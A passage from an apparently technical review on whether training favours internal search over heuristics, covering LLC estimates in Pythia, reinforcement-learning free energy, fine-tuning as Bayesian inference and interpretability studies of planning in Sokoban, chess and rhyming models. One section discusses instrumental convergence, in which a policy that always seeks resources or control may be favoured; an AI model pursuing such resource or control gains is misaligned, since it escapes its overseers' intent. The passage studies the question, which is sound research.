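Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of much larger models from Pythia, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Since nobody knows the true λ of such a model, they compared the estimates with an independent measurement of how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a fixed amount.

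Models with higher local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates were less compressible. One compression method was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. With this method, the relationship between LLC estimates and compressibility was close to linear over a large part of training. The estimates mostly rose during training.

This agreement is evidence that the estimates measure something real, but it is partly expected, because both procedures disturb the weights and record the change in loss. It also concerns fairly large disturbances, while the free energy depends on tolerances near 1/n. The rising trend gives no sign that a more degenerate mechanism replaced the heuristics as a whole, though a replacement in one part of the network could have occurred without showing up in the trend.

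### A circuit to check the estimates against

LLC estimates would be easier to interpret if researchers already knew what each part of the network did. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, worked this out for one task in Pythia-1B. They note that others have applied singular learning theory's methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers, but that no earlier study at this scale could compare its results with an independently identified mechanism.

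In the bracket-matching task, the model reads a string of nested brackets of four kinds and must predict a closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the open brackets with the latest on top. Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. It ranks the correct closing bracket first among the whole vocabulary 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

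The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP (a small feedforward network), which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues disabled components and then restored them until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. From this and other tests, they identified a circuit of 26 components that encode the brackets, update the stack, read off the required bracket type and produce the answer.

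To test this account, they removed the stack information from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured every component at all 154 released checkpoints. They defined a component's importance as the change in the model's predictions when they set its output to zero. They also measured the Fisher trace, which sums the curvature of the loss over the component's weights. This loss was the difference between the model's predictions before and after a change to the weights, so the trained weights were always at an exact minimum.

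Changes in the Fisher trace between consecutive checkpoints tended to correlate with changes in importance. Across the 144 components, the median partial rank correlation was 0.51, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

This correlation is with curvature, not a sampled LLC. Much of it also reflects a trend common to the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own importance with the median importance of all components.

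They also calculated a quantity closer to λ, which counts the directions that the data constrain. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × sμ/(1 + sμ),

where s is larger when the sampler gives more weight to the loss or lets the weights move further. The contribution is close to ½ when sμ is large and close to zero when it is small. At a high value of s, changes in this count had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it.

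Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more important mainly by getting stronger along directions that the data already constrain. This raises its curvature but leaves the number of constrained directions much the same. A network could therefore come to rely on a general mechanism without a noticeable change in λ.

The results may also not carry over to ordinary text. In the final model, the LLC estimates and the importance of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. However, the natural-text test had just 177 closing brackets, and the researchers hadn't checked that the model uses the same circuit there.

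### How much of the estimate is curvature

The main claimed advantage of λ over older measures is that it detects degeneracy that curvature misses, as in the loss w₁²w₂⁴. To measure how much this adds in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues moved each component's weights in random directions and compared the rise in loss with the rise expected from curvature alone.

| Size of the change, relative to typical weights | Median gap between actual and predicted rise in loss |
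|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.65% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 9.8% |

Nearly all the 2.5% changes preserved the model's predictions, but many of the 40% changes did not. So when a change preserves the model's predictions, curvature explains almost all of the loss. In the final model, the LLC estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the 144 components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

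Curvature can detect one kind of degeneracy, unused parameters, because the loss has no curvature along them. But these estimates contain very little information about higher-order flatness, which distinguishes singular learning theory from simply counting the parameters that matter.

This also limits what we can learn from the study about backups. In theory, if either of two heuristics is enough on its own, the second adds nothing to λ. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B back each other up, since disabling all of them does far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Yet their joint LLC estimate was only 5.8% lower than the sum of the eight separate estimates. At the setting used, the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and the Fisher trace of a group is the sum of its members' traces. The small size of the reduction may therefore result from the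 setting, and doesn't show that backups raise λ.

The count of constrained directions didn't level off either, as it would if the component had a fixed λ at these scales. It grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s between s = 10⁴ and s = 10⁶, and faster beyond that. As with the scaling laws, the data seem to determine more parameters as the resolution improves.

Whether the curvature rises or falls during training can depend on the units used for changes in the weights. For the MLP in the third layer, half the Fisher trace fell from 2.80 to 0.51 during training when Ji and colleagues measured changes relative to the size of the final weights. It rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they measured changes relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint, because the weights grew during training. The true λ doesn't depend on the units, but an estimate this far from the limit does, so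 a falling estimate is not enough to show that a network has become more degenerate.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

LLC estimates by Langevin sampling rely on the spring-like penalty to keep the weights near the trained network. Ji and colleagues found that the penalty did not do this in Pythia-1B.

With the settings for their own survey of all 144 components, the weights typically moved 4.8 times their usual size from their starting values. Sampling the whole final model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.83. When the loss no longer influenced the sampling, so that the weights moved almost entirely at random, the average was 11.59.

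When a sampler destroys the model in this way, the LLC estimate can rise simply because the trained model improves. The estimate is proportional to the disturbed model's loss minus the trained model's loss, so it rises as the trained model's loss falls if the disturbed model's loss stays about the same. In Pythia-1B, the estimate for the whole model correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the model's loss across the checkpoints.

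This explanation works best early in training. For strings with four kinds of bracket, a constant disturbed loss accounts for 92% of the variation in the estimate across all checkpoints, but only 49% from step 2,000 onwards. The sampled estimates for single components also contain some information beyond the loss. Urdshals and colleagues used different settings, so their estimates may not have the same fault, but a rising estimate from a coarse sampler is hard to interpret.

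Ji and colleagues also tried settings closer to the standard ones, with a spring constant γ of 100 and the theoretically recommended nβ, which is 636 for their data, but this didn't solve the problem. None of the 48 sampling runs stayed in the region where the model kept its predictions. With small steps, the sampler found weights that fitted its small batches better than the trained weights did, so most of the estimates of λ were negative, although λ itself can't be. With larger steps, the runs on the MLPs and on the whole model diverged.

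The spring was too weak because, by a rough calculation, it alone lets each weight move by about 1/√γ. That is 0.1 when γ is 100, while a typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.02. When Ji and colleagues raised γ to a million, every run stayed close to the trained model, but the spring and the noise then outweighed the loss, so the sampler explored nearly the same points whatever the loss was. They concluded that no adjustment of the spring can both keep the sampler inside the permitted region and leave it sensitive to the loss, so researchers have to impose the region directly.

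### Temperature, localization and known answers

The temperature is a problem in the smaller models too. Hoogland and colleagues calculated nβ for their language model from the batch size of 100 rather than the amount of training data, which gives about 22, far below the theoretical value. In effect, they measured the degeneracy that matters to a learner that has seen a hundred sequences. They used the smaller value because a larger nβ requires smaller steps and therefore much longer runs. Each of their 20 sampling runs for the language model had 200 steps.

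Simple losses with a known λ show how much these choices matter. Take a single parameter with loss μw²/2, for which λ = ½. With the spring included, the estimator's exact average is

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

If nβ is 22 and γ is 100, a parameter with curvature μ = 1 contributes 0.09 to the estimate, and one with μ = 100 contributes 0.48. Both should contribute ½, so the estimator undercounts parameters that have a weak effect on the loss. As a result, a network can appear to become more complex just because its loss surface gets steeper.

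The estimator also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum, which is rarely true during training. Suppose the loss is (w − 0.2)²/2 and sampling starts at w = 0, with nβ and γ both equal to 100. The sampled points then have a lower average loss than the starting point, so the estimate is −1.25 instead of the true value of ½.

Other researchers have estimated λ accurately in some networks where its value is known, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the method is accurate for transformers. They are more confident in the ranking of the estimates than in their size.

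The results of Ji and colleagues partly support this. In their survey, the loss was still rising in the second half of the recorded steps for about 90% of the component measurements, so the sampler had not settled. Averaging only the last 60 steps instead of the whole run typically raised the larger estimates by a factor of about 1.9 but hardly changed the ranking of the components. Changing how they scaled the disturbances to different weights affected the ranking more, and in the final model it raised the correlation between the LLC estimates and importance from 0.64 to 0.86.

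### The missing comparison with search

No one appears to have estimated λ for a circuit shown to perform search. The bracket circuit tracks a state and reads the answer from it, and an induction head copies from earlier text. Neither generates several candidates and chooses among them. Their LLCs are therefore evidence about general mechanisms, but not about how much generating and evaluating alternatives adds to λ.

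The bracket study suggests some safeguards for comparing a search circuit with equivalent heuristics. Researchers should measure both in the same units and allow only weight changes that preserve the predictions. Repeating the measurement at increasing values of s would show whether the difference in λ stabilizes or changes sign.

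## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions. Search seems more likely to develop here than in text prediction, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions may collect more reward than one that follows fixed rules. Watanabe's formula doesn't cover this kind of training, since rewards are not probabilities and the agent's behaviour determines which data it sees. Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to handle both problems.

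### Regret in place of loss

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the record of one episode, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The regret G(w) is the best achievable average return minus the average return of the policy with parameters w.

In the extended theory, regret takes the place of loss and trajectories take the place of samples. After n trajectories, the posterior density at w is proportional to

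exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w),

where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from those trajectories and φ is the prior. The exponential comes from a convention in control theory, in which probability falls exponentially with cost.

Unlike a loss in nats, a reward has no natural unit, so the crossover depends on how the developer scales the reward. Suppose two policies differ by 200 in λ and by 0.1 in regret, with equal constants. The crossover is at about 19,800 trajectories. If the developer gives ten points for each success instead of one, the gap in regret becomes 1 and the crossover moves to about 1,460, although the task is the same.

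Most of the trajectories come from earlier versions of the policy, which behaved differently. To estimate the regret of w from such a trajectory, we multiply the trajectory's regret by an importance weight, which is the probability of the trajectory under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. This estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. If the earlier policy chose between up and left at random, a particular path of 20 moves had a probability of about one in a million. A policy that always takes this path would give it a weight of about a million, so one trajectory could dominate the estimate.

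The theorem gives the free energy of a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret:

F = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

Here λ is the volume exponent of the regret instead of the loss. The conclusions about crossovers drawn from the original formula all still hold, with a gap in regret replacing the gap in loss.

The theorem's main condition is that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best average return achievable from the same starting point. This holds if the environment responds predictably to every action and the network can represent an optimal policy, even if the starting point is random. The theorem doesn't apply to most games with dice, shuffled cards or unpredictable opponents, because a lucky player can beat the best possible average.

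Chance variation in the data can then outweigh a difference in λ, as in the fair-coin example for pretraining. Suppose an agent can either take a certain reward of ½ or bet on a fair coin for a reward of 0 or 1, and the data come from a policy that chose each action half the time. After a million trials, the estimated total regrets of always betting and never betting typically differ by about 700, and offsetting that would take a gap of about 50 in λ.

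A policy that is only locally optimal, as a set of heuristics may well be, must also satisfy a variance condition similar to the one for pretraining. Elliott and colleagues note that researchers have to check this condition case by case.

### From a fixed drift to seeking the goal

To test the theory, they trained networks to move a mouse, which could start anywhere, to a piece of cheese in an open 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, discounted by 2% for each extra move. They trained 25 networks from different random initializations and estimated the LLC at several points in each phase.

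| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drift | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies in that direction | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed nearly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases, while the LLC rose. The most general policy was therefore the least degenerate of the three, and it was favoured because it had lower regret. This fits the version of the claim in which a general mechanism has the higher λ but performs better, and is evidence against the version in which it is favoured because it is simpler.

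In one run, stopping after 2,000 gradient steps would have produced an agent that sought the corner instead of the cheese. With a discount of only 1% per move, the switch from drifting to corner-seeking came later, and some networks never sought the corner. This also fits the theory, because a smaller discount makes a slow route almost as good as a fast one, which shrinks the gap in regret.

During the cheese-seeking phase, the LLC estimate fell slowly in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler representations of the same behaviour. We would expect this kind of change if degeneracy mattered once performance had levelled off, but the experiment doesn't show that one mechanism replaced another.

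In Pythia-1B, the LLC estimates mostly mirrored the model's loss. If a similar dependence on regret had produced the pattern here, the estimates would be a linear function of regret. The relationship was clearly not linear in the 23 runs that went through all three phases, which rules out the simplest form of this explanation.

The researchers also came close to comparing a specialized and a general policy with equal regret. They estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking are both optimal. The estimate often spiked or changed direction at the switch between the two policies, but it varied too much within and between runs to show which had the lower λ.

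The timing fits the formula less well. A linear fit to the switching times shows the policy moving from drifting to corner-seeking at about 1,000 gradient steps, or at least 9.6 million trajectories. In about 14% of random layouts, the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse, away from the top and left walls. The drifting policy misses it in nearly 80% of these cases, while the corner-seeking policy always finds it. These layouts alone create a regret gap of about 0.06 between the two policies. Given this gap, equal constants and the measured LLCs, the formula predicts that the posterior will switch within about 16,000 trajectories, or fewer than two gradient steps.

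The networks therefore took more than 500 times as long to switch as the formula suggests. A large difference in the constants could explain part of the delay, but SGD may just need many steps to learn the new behaviour. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these networks, because they use ReLU units and can only approach a policy that never makes a wrong move. Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

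Seeking the cheese in an open grid doesn't require search, either. The network only has to compare two positions and move to reduce the distance. The experiment did not test for planning circuits like those researchers have reported in other game-playing agents.

### One policy for many environments

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat it partly as a hypothesis about data, in which large networks may keep discovering and reinforcing the same patterns because those patterns are useful for so many goals. Elliott and colleagues restate the idea in terms of free energy.

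Suppose an agent trains in many different environments. The optimal policy recognizes each environment and acts in a way tailored to it. But if gaining resources or control helps in most of them, a policy that always tries to gain them may be simpler to represent than the optimal one. Its λ is then lower, and the posterior may give it more weight even though its regret is higher.

This argument favours the common policy only below the crossover. Suppose a tailored rule adds 50 to λ and raises the average return in its own environment by 0.01. With equal constants, adding the rule lowers the free energy once that environment has supplied about 55,000 trajectories. This figure does not depend on the total number of environments. Doubling both the number of environments and the total number of trajectories leaves the balance the same. Running more episodes in the same environments moves the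 posterior towards tailored behaviour.

The common policy is a general mechanism, but more data eventually count against it. Training on many environments with few episodes in each would favour it most. More data would not remove resource-gaining behaviour if it is part of the best policy in most environments, because the tailored policies will also gain resources.

Nobody appears to have tested the argument experimentally. A policy that gains resources also need not use search, since an agent could gain them by habit. The tailored policies might need more planning than the common one, and the preference for simplicity would then disfavour search.

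### The pretrained model as a prior

Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from a pretrained model, and developers often penalize moving too far from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this penalty turns the pretrained model into a Bayesian prior.

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model writes the text x, π(x) the probability under the fine-tuned model, and r(x) the reward. Training maximizes

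E[r(x)] − τ KL(π, π₀),

where both terms are averages over texts from the fine-tuned model. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)), a measure of how far the two models differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = τ log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

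τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood.

If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0, the log odds of a correct answer rise by exactly 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, that multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

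| Chance of a correct answer before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 69% |
| One in a million | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% |

The optimum π* doesn't depend on the number of training samples, so more training brings the model closer to π* without changing it. Under π*, two texts with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities. If a model originally reaches the right answer nine times as often by a remembered trick as by comparing several options in writing, the ratio is still nine to one at the optimum.

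This posterior is over texts, though, and doesn't tell us what happens inside the network. To compare internal search with heuristics, we need a prior over parameters. One way to model fine-tuning is to centre a Gaussian prior on the pretrained weights. The distance between those weights and a new solution then contributes to the constant term. Elliott and colleagues omit the prior from their analysis because it affects only terms that don't grow with n, but they acknowledge that it can matter at small n and can delay or remove a crossover.

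In fine-tuning, this contribution could be very large. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.001, and building a planner requires changing a million weights by 0.01 each. The constant then rises by 50 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a better policy can reduce total regret by at most 10 million over 10 million trajectories. The posterior would therefore still favour the pretrained heuristics even if the planner got every answer right and the heuristics got every answer wrong. If the planner's λ were also lower by a million, that would offset about 16 million more, which is still not enough.

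If the pretrained model already contains search, the same prior favours it. Fine-tuning might then only have to make the model use search more often, and small changes to the weights could be enough for that. So the effect of fine-tuning depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining.

Many developers of reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimal model then writes only the texts with the highest reward, however unlikely they were under the pretrained model. But the pretrained model still determines which texts are sampled during training, and the model can't learn from successful texts that are never sampled.

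### New strategies or more frequent old ones

Researchers have tested this dependence mostly with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A large k can therefore reveal strategies that the model has but rarely uses.

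*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' performance on several mathematics benchmarks when they had only a few attempts at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook the trained ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions that the original model could reach. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning makes existing strategies more frequent.

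A model can also reach a correct answer by luck or faulty reasoning, which inflates pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained models' advantage then held for all values of k. However, a strategy that the original model used once in 100,000 attempts would still look new in such a test.

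Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided much of this uncertainty by generating all the pretraining data themselves. Their small transformer learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

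Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none in the two hardest groups. After it, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered the basic steps after about 12,500 iterations. In a similar test with Boolean circuits, the language model Qwen3-4B also learned shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

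This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add strategies, but the new strategies look more like specialized heuristics than search. The pretrained model had a small set of rules that it could apply anywhere, and reinforcement learning added more and more shortcuts for particular patterns. The token limit probably encouraged this, because it worked much like the penalty on running time that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour heuristics.

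Another way to train on successes is to keep the correct attempts and have the model imitate them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a model trained this way improved faster at first but then levelled off, and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Their reinforcement-learning method compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which made shortcuts less likely if they occurred mainly in failures.

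### What the pretrained model has to supply

Models seem to need the component skills before they can learn to combine them in new ways. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models had to combine stored facts with new information in the prompt. Supervised training on the combined task gave 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only in models that had first learned each skill separately.

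Reinforcement learning can't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks and found that some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps solved the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that problems with no successful attempts provide no signal, and that training needs some outside structure to get started.

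*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the number of training rounds needed for perfect accuracy grows at most in proportion to log((1 − p)/p), where p < 1/3 is the probability that the pretrained model writes out its reasoning. Lowering p from 1% to one in a million only triples this logarithm, but the model then needs about a million attempts to produce a single example to learn from.

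*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two existing ones, then tested them on problems made by joining three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game suits search because there are many combinations to try. The models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and produce new forms of solution. They learned solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before they learned long chains, and some forms remained difficult throughout. Park and colleagues interpret these results as the reuse of smaller subtasks, which a model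 could do with or without search.

Qu reviews two studies that bear more directly on planning. Qin and colleagues divided mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and checking. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at executing solutions they had already learned, while weak planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems. Gandhi and colleagues found that models improved less from reinforcement learning if they didn't already check their work, backtrack or set subgoals. Further pretraining on text rich in these behaviours led to larger gains. These results suggest that written search comes at least partly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning increases its use.

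All these studies examine what models write. A model that lists several options and picks one is searching in its text, but each step may still come from heuristics inside the network. Training could also strengthen internal search without changing the written reasoning much.

### How far the scale has grown

The amount of reinforcement learning varies greatly between models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the released model's reinforcement-learning run, compared with about 25,000 for the largest stage of its continued pretraining. By contrast, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more computing power than pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

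Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains in capability to increased compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on how the gains scale. It also states that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of compute at run time.

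Computing power is a poor guide to n, however. A model may write thousands of tokens in one attempt and receive a single reward at the end, so a run can use as much computing power as pretraining but produce far fewer samples. With 10 million attempts, a λ that is lower by a million offsets a shortfall of 1.6 in average reward, which is more than the entire range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 10 billion attempts, the figure falls to about 0.002. At the smaller scale, simplicity and closeness to the pretrained model could easily outweigh performance. Much longer runs would make a better-performing policy more likely to be favoured, whether or not it uses search.

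## What inspection of trained networks shows about search and heuristics

High reward doesn't show whether a network searches, so researchers have to examine its internal computation. They look for two signs of search. First, the network represents future states in a way that affects its present choice, so altering the representation alters the choice. Second, the network performs better when it can run for more internal steps before acting, since a longer search can find better plans.

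A network can contain information about the future without planning. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the fact. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but the model doesn't plan. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also caution against inferring too much from the mere presence of information.

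A network could show both signs without searching if it worked through only one promising line of action. Internal search also requires several candidates and a criterion for choosing among them, and fewer studies have looked for these.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or simulator. Their network runs the same recurrent layers several times before each move. The agents generalized well and, as a planner would, benefited from extra thinking time.

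Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves in an agent of this type. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an infeasible route with a longer one.

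To test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and edited the agent's activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the longer walking route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along the longer route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the plan they read from its activations predicted its later actions more accurately.

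*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar agent. The network's memory contains many copies of the grid, called channels. In some of them, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in a particular direction. Together, these values mark out routes, which other weights extend one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes leave the same box, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

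Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the route channels.

This agent meets the definition of internal search, since it generates routes, evaluates them and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. But its search relies on simple learned heuristics. The weights that extend a route favour going straight over turning. The training reward deducts 0.1 for each step, yet the values along a route don't record its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. A network that replaces heuristics with search can therefore still use heuristics within the search, which makes it harder to treat the two as separate solutions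 with separate free energies.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, a separate program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

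The main method was activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activations with those from a slightly different position. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Patching the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had far less effect. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

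One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues called this only look-ahead because they had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This is evidence that it weighs alternatives by their later consequences. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move.

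However, the mechanism isn't uniform, since different heads matter for different patterns of captures and some respond more strongly when checkmate is near. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A large set of heuristics about short sequences of moves might pass the same tests.

The network can also find a move by look-ahead and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

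The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while the correct moves were often sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to make the opponent's threats count less in the network's choice of move, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They also ran the tree search that supplies the network's training targets, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct moves. The training objective would therefore have favoured these moves if the positions had occurred in training.

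These results fit a mixture of search and heuristics in which the heuristics survive because they are useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2,268 and the version without the last layer had 1,670, so the complete network should score about 97% against that version. The last layer surely does more than make play safer, so we can't attribute the whole gain to safer play. But the gain shows why a network that can look ahead may still do better with a layer that sometimes overrules what the search finds. The free energy formula allows for this, since more data can make it worthwhile to have both search and heuristics.

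### Rhymes and articles in language models

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The model already had an internal representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the second line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model could end the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme.

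Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, did the same for first lines with another, and added the difference between the two averages to the activations at the end of a new line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. To check whether those words prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the ending. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Since even the smallest models showed some of this behaviour, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal.

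Two other studies suggest that much of this behaviour needs little planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared models from three families. In the larger models, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to that rhyme, in 63% of completions at the best layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. These two models relied on the rhyme word in the first line throughout, and a model that can attend to that word when it needs a rhyme has less need for a stored plan.

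Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test for planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word later, and also to write a context that suits the word. In couplets, the larger models met the first condition. When the researchers changed the rhyme represented at the end of the first line, the new rhyme appeared in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

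The models did better on a shorter task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening that representation corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

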